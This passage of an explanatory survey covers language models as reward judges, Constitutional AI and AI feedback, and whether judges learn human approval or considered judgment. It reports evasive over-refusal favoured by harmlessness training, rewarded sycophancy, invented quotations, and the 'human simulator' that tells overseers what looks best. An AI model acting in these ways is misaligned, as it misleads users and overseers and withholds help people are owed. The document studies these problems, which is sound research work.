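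A developer can make the assumption more plausible by choosing the text the model is trained on. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recover a reward from models fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers, most of them written by other language models. Raw log-probability favours short answers, so they offset this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, which again gives a log-ratio. In one example, they took a correct solution to a problem about overtime paid at 1.2 times the normal rate and changed the 1.2 to 2.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. The examples define what counts as a good answer, so the reward can be no better than the judgment of whoever chose them.

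An instruction can also select part of what the model has learned. Li and colleagues put a description of one of four fields in the prompt and tested each version on preferences from all four. With the academic description, the model agreed with 76.9% of the academic preferences, compared with 30.4% with the entertainment description. So the reward doesn't depend only on how often a reply appears on the web, although the model still learned to interpret the instruction from its training.

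### What the untrained reward can do

On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues compared their reward with other ways of using the same untrained judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy in per cent and includes a well-known trained reward model for comparison. In the hard pairs, the worse reply has the more elaborate style.

| Judge | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response likelihood | 70.2 | 86.9 | 49.4 |
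| Yes/No verdict, same model | 64.6 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| Scalar head (Skywork, 8B) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 46.6 |

Response likelihood matched the trained model without using preference labels of its own. But the Yes/No question did better on the hard pairs, where the response with the better style is the worse answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned, which means its developers had already trained it on answers they considered good, so the result is weak evidence that a model can learn what good answers look like from web text alone.

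The reward in this test also differed from the one in the theory. Li and colleagues gave each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03, which a reply reaches after about 50 tokens. The values V don't cancel when the weights are unequal, so the score is no longer the log-probability of the reply plus a constant. The score also depends heavily on how the reply opens, because the earliest tokens have the most weight.

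They also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Before training, the model sometimes drifted from a solution into irrelevant code, and making probable text more probable may have been enough to stop this. Fan and colleagues' policy gained 13 points even when an untrained scalar head supplied its reward.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept that logits can serve as Q but object that the resulting reward measures how likely a step is rather than whether it follows logically, a problem they call "mimetic bias". In their method, the model samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a check on the outcome, and learns from what they have in common. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% above standard rewards of this type. The outcome check adds information that likelihood lacks, but no such check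 exists for a message about a friend's novel.

### The same labels, scored differently

Another option is to train the log-ratio on preference pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues proposed. Razin and colleagues compared this with a scalar head that differed only in how it calculated the reward.

Their simplest experiment uses statements that a person can agree or disagree with, and agreement counts as the better response. The preferred responses in training included "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones included "Considering the statement, I say no". The team trained judges on 80 statements, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They then tested the judges on 40 new statements, and also with reworded responses such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

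| Responses | Statements | Scalar head | Response likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | New | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The response-likelihood judges' accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing. They had learned to prefer agreement expressed in one set of words, but when tested with the other set, they preferred disagreement almost every time.

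### Why a synonym can lose

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so "yes" and "certainly" compete for the same place. Suppose the model can answer with one of four words, and one training step on the pair "yes" over "no" raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. With β at 1, the rewards are:

| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
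| yes | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.55 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.55 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.55 |

The label has lowered the reward of "certainly", which means the same as the preferred answer. "Certainly" and "nope" now have the same reward, so the judge has learned nothing about which is better.

A scalar head avoids the competition for probability because it scores hidden representations. If pretraining has given "yes" and "certainly" similar representations, a label that raises the score of "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

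For longer replies, Razin and colleagues work out how a training step changes the reward of a new reply, with the backbone frozen. Each token a in the new reply interacts with each token b in the preferred reply. The interaction is the similarity of the two hidden representations just before those tokens, multiplied by

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − π(a | b's context) − π(b | a's context) + overlap,

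where the overlap measures how closely the model's predictions in the two contexts agree. The rejected reply contributes in the same way with the opposite sign.

Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and a third word 0.2. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. For "yes" against "yes", ρ is 0.38, but for "certainly" against "yes" it is −0.42. Two different words that fit equally well in each other's place, as synonyms often do, get a negative coefficient. Training can therefore push synonyms of the preferred answer down and synonyms of the rejected answer up. In the four-word example the two effects cancelled because both answers followed the same text. In the experiment the preferred and rejected responses opened differently, so the effects didn't have to cancel, which would explain how accuracy fell below 50%.

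Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) mention a more general difficulty in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. When the state is the exact sequence of tokens, even a small change of wording produces a state the reward model has probably never been trained on.

### What the theorem assumes

Razin and colleagues also prove that a response-likelihood judge can fit its training pairs perfectly while its accuracy on any pair of responses that did not appear in training stays at exactly 0.5, however long the training lasts. The proof follows the four-word example. An unseen token's row in the output layer never changes, so the difference in reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero.

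The scalar head does better only if pretraining has arranged the hidden representations well. Training converges to the direction u that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin, and the judge ranks a new pair correctly whenever u does. In the agreement experiment, this direction, computed from the models before any reward training, correctly ranked all the reworded pairs with instruction-tuned models and about 97% with base models. Pretraining had therefore already put the different ways of agreeing on the same side.

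The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the backbone stays frozen, every response is a single token, and both judges can fit the training set. Real replies share most of their words with the training data, so a complete failure to generalize is unlikely. But the same weakness appeared in experiments that trained all the weights on longer responses.

### Reworded replies and new subjects

The comparison is less one-sided with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained judges from six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on 2,000 pairs of chat replies or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. For the chat judges, GPT-4.1 reworded the test replies or translated them into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

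| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Response likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated replies | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The scalar head is better when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. This probably includes the new chat pairs, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. When judges trained on chat assessed maths and code, response likelihood scored almost 10 points higher than the scalar head. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. The advantage didn't carry over to judges trained on maths, which performed close to chance on other subjects in both formats.

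The team ruled out two simpler explanations for the scalar head's advantage. One was that response likelihood uses the hidden representations in the middle of a reply as well as at the end, but the gap remained when they trained scalar heads on the intermediate representations too. The other was that response likelihood is measured relative to a reference model, but the gap remained when they removed the reference model.

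These results don't contradict the good RM-Bench score of the untrained reward. Raw log-probability is the pretraining prior itself, whereas the log-ratio divides the original prior out and keeps what the labels have changed. A model could rank replies well before training and still extend new labels badly to other wordings. (Christian and colleagues use log-ratios for yet another purpose, to compare what two base models favour.)

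### Judging without being able to write

A response-likelihood judge has to raise the probability of good replies, but it can recognise correct replies that it is very unlikely to write. Razin and colleagues show that to rank correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin δ, the model never has to multiply the total probability of the correct ones by more than exp(δ/β). With δ at 0.02 and β at 0.01, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can become a perfect judge while that chance stays below eight in a billion.

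They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, a response-likelihood judge with 1 billion weights told valid routes from invalid ones on new networks with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the scalar head. When they sampled one route per network from the response-likelihood model, none was valid, even for the networks it had trained on.

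So the need to generate replies isn't what limits this format. A model could learn to prefer honesty in messages to friends while remaining very unlikely to write such a message.

### Predicting a verdict instead of the reply

Razin and colleagues also trained judges to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about each response, without written reasoning. These judges generalized perfectly to the reworded agreements and disagreements, as the scalar heads did. They were also more robust to rewording than response likelihood was in the experiments with chat and maths data.

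Response likelihood and the Yes/No verdict are both native formats, but they require the model to predict different words. For a verdict, the reply is part of the input, and its words affect the score only through the hidden representation. Training changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so reply words such as "certainly" and "yes" no longer compete with each other for probability. If a new reply has a representation similar to that of a good training reply, training on the good reply's label never makes "Yes" less probable for the new one. Bad training replies have a less regular effect, so the match with the scalar head isn't exact.

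Li and colleagues treat the Yes/No verdict as a special case of their own reward, with "Yes" as the response and everything before it as the request. Their proof is hard to apply to this case because it compares two responses to the same request, so that V(x) cancels. When a judge answers "Yes" or "No" about replies A and B in turn, the request contains a different reply each time, and V(x) no longer cancels.

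For the woman with the dull novel, the developer can therefore get two different predictions from the same model. The first is how likely the model is to write reply A word for word, which depends on every choice of phrase. The second is how likely "Yes" is to follow the question of whether reply A is good advice. Only the second lets a label on one honest reply reliably help another that uses different words, and only if the model represents the two replies as similar. A model asked for a verdict can still favour text to which it assigns high probability, because the reply's wording is part of its input.

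## Constitutional critique: how a model fills in what a principle leaves open

A developer who asks a model "Is this good advice?" leaves the meaning of "good" to the model. She can narrow it down with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model applies when it criticises, revises or compares replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used one to train an assistant to avoid harmful replies without human labels for harmfulness, although people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Their method is a series of text-prediction tasks. In each task, the principle is a sentence or two long, and the model has to work out what it means for the case at hand.

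### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model that has been trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app. The software then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in the reply. The model continues the text with a critique, writing that hacking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.

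The principle lists the faults but doesn't mention wifi or privacy, so the model has to fill in what hacking does to the neighbour, whether that counts as one of the faults, and how serious it is.

The model then receives another instruction, to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises against the hacking. The principle covers only what to remove, so the model chooses what to put in its place. It could refuse in one line, explain the objection, or suggest asking the neighbour for the password.

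Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harm and ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally still less harmful than the original replies. Large models did about as well when asked for a revision straight away, so they can apparently often identify what to change without first writing out the reasons. Small models did better with a critique first.

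### A comparison that becomes a label

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model, usually one with pretraining only, reads the prompt, a principle and the two replies, labelled (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The software takes the probability of each answer and normalises:

label for A = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, the label is 0.75. These labels train a numerical reward model, which then trains the policy.

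The principle's contribution to this step is the standard of comparison. One of the 16 asks for the less harmful reply, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model has to supply its own picture of such a person. (Whether its answer then reports an opinion or a fact about what is good is a separate question.)

Labels such as 0.75 worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1, probably because the feedback model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But when Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as with other judges that reason first. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme replies. The team therefore clamped the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8, which helped slightly, and then to between 0.4 and 0.6, which helped more.

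This limit is strong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model to score the two replies 4.6 apart, compared with 1.4 for a label of 0.8 and only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Reasoning makes nearly every label extreme, so clamping moves nearly all of them to 0.4 or 0.6. The reward model then learns which reply the feedback model preferred, but almost nothing about how strongly. If the feedback model prefers the wrong reply, clamping weakens the error but doesn't reverse it.

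### What "less harmful" leaves to the model

Suppose a man writes that the full dose of paracetamol on the packet isn't stopping his toothache. His dentist can't see him until Monday, and he asks whether he can take ibuprofen as well. Reply A says that most healthy adults can take both within the packet limits, lists who should avoid ibuprofen, and tells him to get urgent help if his face swells. Reply B says that it can't give medical advice and that he should ask a doctor. The principle is "choose the less harmful response". To apply it, the model has to settle at least the following:

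- whether the two drugs are safe together, and for whom
- what he will do after reading reply B, since he might ring a pharmacist or might take more paracetamol than his liver can handle
- whether a weekend of pain counts as harm from a reply, or only injuries that come from following its advice
- how many people in pain weigh as much as one serious injury
- whether to judge the reply for this man alone or for everyone who might send the same message, including a few with kidney disease
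- whether it harms an adult to withhold information that he could read on a packet.

Pharmacology and evidence about patients could settle the questions about the drugs and about his behaviour. The others are questions of value. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reply A stops the pain but causes a stomach bleed in one case in 2,000, while reply B leaves everyone in pain until Monday. Which reply does less harm depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a weekend of toothache, and the principle doesn't specify that. If a bleed is as bad as 1,000 weekends of toothache, A does half as much harm as B. If it is as bad as 5,000, A does two and a half times as much.

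Anthropic's researchers met this ambiguity when they measured harmlessness. In earlier work they had asked annotators for the more harmless reply, which favoured refusals like B. For *Constitutional AI* they told annotators to prefer a reply that engages with the question when both are harmless. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) then measured the harmlessness of three assistants in two ways. One assistant had become evasive during training. It appeared the most harmless when each conversation was rated separately, but when annotators compared replies and marked down evasion, its score fell late in training.

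Spizzirri (2026) makes a similar point in *The Specification Trap* about the instruction to be helpful and harmless, which names two conflicting values but doesn't settle which has priority in a given case. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that such values have no correct weighting. If he is right, a longer principle can record a choice between them, but someone or something still has to make that choice.

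### One general principle against many specific ones

If the model provides most of the content, a very short constitution should work nearly as well as a long one. Bai and colleagues found early signs of this. Using more principles in the revision stage didn't noticeably change how harmless the revisions were.

Kundu and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly by comparing specific principles with general ones. The specific principles opposed five traits in an AI's replies, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The nine general principles all amounted to choosing whatever is best for humanity. A feedback model with 175 billion weights used each set of principles to label the same pairs of replies to the same questions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. Any difference between the two reward models therefore came from the principles.

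On some of the nine related traits tested, the general principles did almost as well as the specific ones. They were weakest on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. Another reward model, trained with the general principles on a wider range of questions, identified ordinary harmful replies better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

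The general principles are more specific than "do what's best for humanity" suggests. In several of them, the question is which reply shows an AI putting humanity's interests ahead of its own, which comes close to describing power-seeking and self-preservation. The feedback model also saw a few worked examples of the labelling task, so it didn't have to rely on the principle alone.

The general principles appeared to work only when the reward model had 175 billion weights, and performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion. The same large feedback model produced the labels in every case, so the smaller reward models failed to learn from labels that the largest one could use. Each label records only which of two replies was preferred, so the reward model has to learn what the preferred replies have in common. Pretraining seems to have given the largest model a concept close enough to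 the one used in labelling to make this possible.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) compared labels from a language model with labels from people. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the annotators. Their labeller, from Google's PaLM 2 family, predicted "1" or "2" to indicate the better reply. They ran each comparison with the replies in both orders and averaged the results.

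When people compared the policy trained on AI labels with the fine-tuned model it started from, they preferred the policy 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful replies. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, and neither was significantly different, statistically, from the figure for AI labels. On prompts that invite harmful replies, people rated 88% of the replies harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

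Lee and colleagues also varied the labeller's instructions. In the short version, they essentially asked which reply was better. The detailed version resembled the guidelines that human annotators get. The table shows the percentage of the labeller's choices that matched people's.

| Instructions | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
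| Short, with written reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

On this kind of task, the choice of model matters much more than the wording of the standard. Detailed instructions made a difference of at most 1.3 points. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, the next size up 73.8%, and the largest 78.0%, though some of that gap arises because smaller models more strongly favour one position in the prompt. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of instructions, because people agree with one another on only about 73–77% of these summaries, which leaves the largest model little room to improve.

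The labeller disagreed with people on about 30% of the harmlessness pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels produced more replies that people called harmless. The human labels may have been noisy. The labeller may also have favoured refusals, which do well when people rate each reply separately, as Kundu and colleagues' evasive assistant did. If it did, the 88% partly reflects a particular view of harm.

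Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, using the labeller's grade for each reply directly as the reward. The grade was a probability-weighted average of scores from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the researchers first trained a reward model on preferences from a labeller of the same size. Either the reward model loses some information when it learns from the labeller's verdicts, or it becomes outdated as the policy's replies change.

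### Changing the principle

Reversing a principle is a harsher test than shortening it. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this using a method that involves no training. The model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then grades its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any grade is below 3, it writes a critique and a revision. They ran the method on 500 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, first with a constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, then with "harmlessness" replaced by "harmfulness".

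The average harmlessness score, graded by a GPT-4.1 judge, fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. The replies became more combative, but the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests, and it refused 12% of them altogether. Its existing training evidently outweighed the new text. That is reassuring if someone malicious writes the constitution, but it also means that harmless replies are poor evidence that a model is following the principle it was given, since it would have given much the same replies under the opposite principle.

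Unusual principles had a much larger effect. One constitution asked for historical parallels from outside the West, consequences for the next seven generations, and ten other things models don't normally include. GPT-4.1-mini scored 1.68 out of 5 on this list without seeing it, 4.55 with the list in its prompt, and 4.65 after critique and revision. For Claude Haiku 3.5, critique and revision reduced violations from 47% to 13%.

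A model can follow these principles by making visible additions to its replies, without giving up anything it learned in earlier training. Sometimes the additions don't fit the question. Another constitution called for references to major events in American history. When a parent asked how to get a child to do chores, the revised reply recommended using the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad as illustrations.

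Bell and colleagues also ran Self-Refine for comparison, an older method in which a model repeatedly criticises and improves its own answer. When they used it unmodified, the feedback was sometimes based on principles the model had most likely learned in earlier training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than on the constitution they had supplied.

Bell and colleagues responded by rewriting the prompts to list every principle, tell the model to organise its critique by principle, and include examples of what counted as following each one. With these prompts, one round of Self-Refine left a violation rate of 1.8% on the list of twelve unusual principles, compared with 3.5% for their own method, though Self-Refine used about twice as many tokens. They don't report how often the drift occurred or how much of it remained. With ordinary principles, a developer would have trouble noticing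 it, because a critique that calls for harmlessness looks the same whether the model got the idea from the constitution or from its earlier training.

### Reading the same rule twice

A rule that leaves much to the reader's judgment may also produce different verdicts on similar cases, including when people apply it. Bell and colleagues asked 50 participants whether replies violated given principles, and the participants agreed with one another 80% to 85% of the time. The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with them slightly more often, 81% to 89% of the time.

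Courts have long had to decide cases that existing rules don't settle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes judges weighing considerations such as justice and policy in these cases, then publishing reasons that guide later judges. The feedback model's verdict token records no reasons, and the model doesn't consult its earlier verdicts before giving the next one.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies from American law. The first adds instructions for interpreting a rule to the prompt, modelled on the canons that courts use. Courts often read a word in light of its neighbours, so "harmful" in a list with "racist", "toxic" and "illegal" would refer more to wrongdoing than to the side effects of ibuprofen. The second remedy rewrites a rule repeatedly until it produces more consistent readings, much as an agency issues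 detailed regulations under a broad statute. Both showed initial promise in reducing inconsistency.

A developer wants more than consistency, since a model can be perfectly consistent whichever of two replies it always prefers. A developer who keeps whichever wording of a principle makes the verdicts agree may end up with the one that best fits the model's existing preferences.

### Known norms or unwritten values

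An optimistic reading of these results is that brief principles work because the model learned the relevant norms in pretraining, and the principle only has to select among them. In the same way, a hospital can tell a new nurse to be considerate without defining the word, because she already knows how people treat one another. The results with larger models support this reading, since a model that had learned little about harm could hardly match human labels when instructed only to choose the better reply.

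The same evidence also supports a more worrying reading, in which values that nobody wrote gain the authority of the text. Anyone can read "do what's best for humanity" and agree with it, but what it means for the man with toothache depends on the model. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a much shorter constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque model. Caputo asks whose values should decide when a judge or a model has to choose between competing readings of a rule. Lee and colleagues warn that a model's labels can pass its biases on to the policy, and that further training may amplify them.

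After training on the general principles, Kundu and colleagues' assistants answered "No" to almost every question about whether they would make some statement of belief. When the statement was about welcoming immigrants, one explained that AI systems should not express opinions on social issues that people ought to decide. That position is defensible, but it is not in any of the nine principles, so someone who read only the constitution would not have known that the assistant would take it. It might have come from the feedback model's idea of what is good for humanity, or from training questions that were mostly about an AI's own desires.

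Both readings predict that a short principle and a long one will give similar results, but they differ on whether people would have chosen those results. High average agreement doesn't show which reading is right. If the model and the annotators disagree on 30% of pairs, the disagreements could be scattered errors, or they could all concern people in pain who would rather have an answer than a refusal. A developer would have to examine the disagreements to find out.

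### Putting more into the text

One response is to write down the reasons as well as the rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 is far longer than the list from 2022 and gives reasons for much of its guidance. A reason can exclude readings that the rule alone would allow. If the text explains that medical refusals also do harm, because people in pain will act anyway, then a model can no longer assume that reply B is safe. But it still has to judge how much harm a refusal would do to this man. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, observe that even detailed instructions usually leave considerable freedom in balancing competing considerations.

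Gaebler and colleagues try to make that balance explicit. They split Anthropic's 2026 constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts and giving excessively harsh feedback. A model scores a reply on each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s_k(x, y),

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. Their experiments used 89 of the criteria. For the toothache question, the value of giving the man an answer and the danger of helping him hurt himself become two numbers with two weights, which a developer can read and change.

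The weights had the intended effects. Raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones by the same amount made trained models lean more conservative, including on political topics left out of training. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made replies more helpful but also more harmful, the conflict that Spizzirri describes. Gaebler and colleagues also found from the weights that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was being rewarded, which they could then correct.

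Models still do much of the interpreting. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into criteria, which the researchers' procedure then refined over several passes. The model in training scored the replies, and its rankings of them provided the starting weights. Splitting the constitution therefore replaces one hidden judgment with many smaller ones that people can inspect. People can also inspect the principles DeepSeek-GRM writes for itself, but those change from case to case.

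Another approach takes the principles from people. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows that inferring them from preference labels alone is unreliable. In its example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English, and the other, which the annotator prefers, asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. From that label alone, a model might conclude that people like longer and more precise replies. The annotator's written reasons were that the preferred reply was considerate and the other one a little snarky and dismissive.

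Bell and colleagues therefore have a model turn such reasons into candidate principles, group similar ones, summarise each group and keep the principles that best predict people's choices. They add principles from a survey of what people want from AI in general, because people explaining everyday preferences rarely mention dangers that current models already avoid. People preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from labels alone, both for themselves and for general use. The two constitutions made little difference to benchmark scores, although the model trained on the new one put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination. A language model still rewrites and summarises the reasons, and the result is again a list of short sentences for a model to interpret.

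It may be better to mark some gaps in a constitution than to let the model fill them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that each provision have a traceable justification and a status. A settled provision has general agreement. A contested one appears alongside the minority's version, which has equal standing, and an underdetermined one deliberately leaves the matter to whoever applies it. They have tested the drafting process only in simulation, where it withstood 50% bad actors among the citizens as long as 75% of the drafting committee acted in good faith. For a contested provision, a model could present several reasonable positions, follow the majority's version by default, or refer the case to a person. A feedback model that has to answer (A) or (B) can only follow the default, though a developer could leave such pairs out of the training data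 or send them to human annotators.

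## Whether a verdict reports what people say or what is good

When a judge answers "Yes" to "Is this good advice?", it may be predicting what most people would say, predicting what the developer's annotators would approve, or estimating whether the advice is good. The three usually agree on ordinary cases, so a judge's accuracy on those cases can't show which one it has learned. Theorists disagree about which one pretraining favours, and experiments have so far only partly settled the question.

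### Three targets, one set of labels

In the earlier example, the developer has 500 labelled pairs about everyday honesty, and the preferred reply always recommends telling the truth gently. Most people in a poll would have favoured the same replies. The annotators approved them after a minute's reading and would have stood by them after a long discussion.

A woman writes that her dying father keeps asking whether his brother has forgiven him. She rang the brother yesterday, and he has not forgiven him. The judge has to choose among three replies to her. The table gives a made-up example of how the targets could lead to different verdicts.

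| Target | Reply it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Tell him his brother forgives him | Most people would excuse a kind lie to a dying man |
| Rater's approval | There is no right answer, and the hospice has a counsellor | The annotators have one minute and a guideline against recommending lies, and this reply sounds careful |
| Considered judgment | Say his brother isn't ready yet, and ring the brother again tonight for any kind word she can pass on | After talking it over, the annotators would want to leave room for a real reconciliation |

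If a judge starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three targets, and each target predicts all 500 labels equally well, Bayes' rule leaves those probabilities unchanged. The judge has learned a good deal about honesty from the labels without learning which target to follow.

Adding a label for the dying father is of limited help, because an annotator who has a minute to choose will pick the reply about the counsellor. That label rules out majority opinion, but it also counts against considered judgment. Wherever approval and considered judgment differ, ordinary labels match approval, because approval produced them. If the judge still follows considered judgment, the reason must be its prior.

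### The case for alignment by default

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains how that could happen. Wentworth concedes that predictive power isn't enough, since a perfect simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but doesn't mark which molecules make up a tree. But researchers have found single neurons or simple directions that correspond to "tree" in real neural networks trained to predict. He explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about an object that matters far away from it and drops the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark.

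Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. (He later said that the figure was for the things people care about, and that he was less sure about values themselves.) If systems do form this representation, labels would only have to point to it. Labels are always an imperfect proxy for what people value, but if they are noisy enough to be consistent with those values, a learner can score well by using the representation it already has.

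This requires labels good enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth says that such labels may not exist. Even if the model does represent human values, he gives only a 10–20% chance that training would lead it to use that representation, which puts the approach's overall chance of success at about 10%. A commenter objected that a good predictor will also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and that one of these will probably fit the labels better than the concept of human values does, because labels are things people say. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail.

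Later defenders are more confident. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) adds that a model can't predict text about promises and excuses well without learning that a promise binds the speaker and an excuse concedes that there was a standard to meet. On this view, later training selects from a "normative prior" that already exists.

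The same essay considers the objection that being able to play both a saint and a villain doesn't make an actor a saint. It replies that a model that has learned the whole range of human evaluation has also learned the structure that makes further training work. This is a fair answer to doubts that a language model can become a decent assistant. It doesn't help much with the case of the dying father, because all three targets belong to that range and the essay doesn't show that training selects considered judgment over approval.

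### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the opposing case in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a vault. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine. The system may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict the resulting image. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

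Two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer in human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer. Both give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same loss. When a clever theft leaves the video looking normal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

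If the people labelling the cases ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. A little arithmetic shows how strongly. Suppose the developer's annotators got 3 of her 500 pairs wrong, each time because the worse reply opened with a compliment. A judge that follows considered judgment has to treat those labels as accidents. With an error rate of 0.6%, it gives the full set of labels a probability of

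0.006³ × 0.994⁴⁹⁷ ≈ 1 in 92 million.

A judge that has learned how annotators react to compliments can predict all 500. Unless the first judge had an enormous head start, the labels favour the second. But if the three errors were slips of the mouse, neither judge could have predicted them, and the labels would favour neither. Wentworth's window therefore depends on the kind of error more than on the amount. Random errors leave it open, and predictable ones close it. (Gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian inference, so a real network might switch sooner or later than this suggests.)

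*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the human simulator reasons its way to an answer much as a person would, and does not have a goal of looking good. That reasoning may be simpler to learn than the right way to read the predictor's internal representation.

Language models raise an additional worry because pretraining rewards them for predicting what a person with limited knowledge would write next, mistakes included. This is very close to what a human simulator does. Optimists can reply that some of those people had thought about their subject for years, and that predicting them well takes some grasp of where careful thought leads. Both points have some force, because the training text contains both kinds of writing in unknown proportions.

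Whether the diamond is in the vault is a philosophically simple question, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues chose the example. Advising the dying man's daughter is harder, because a direct translator can only report an estimate the model already has, and a model might represent what many groups say about lying to the dying without separately estimating what she should do.

Behaviour alone often can't show which kind of system produced it. In the discussion of Garriga-Alonso's essay, one reader described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a PDF and getting invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. He took this as a sign that the model was producing whatever would earn approval. Another reader replied that any invented quotation would look like what he wanted, just as an invented weather report looks like a weather report.

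### Writing the prior down

Paul Christiano had approached the problem from another direction in 2020, in a post about better priors as a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the argument. A network's design and training method make some rules easier to learn than others before it sees any data, and a person wouldn't endorse this built-in prior. On questions nobody can check, giving whatever answer would look best to the overseers may be much simpler to learn than answering accurately. Christiano also worried that a network might learn to predict well only as a means to some unrelated goal, and stop once nobody could check its predictions.

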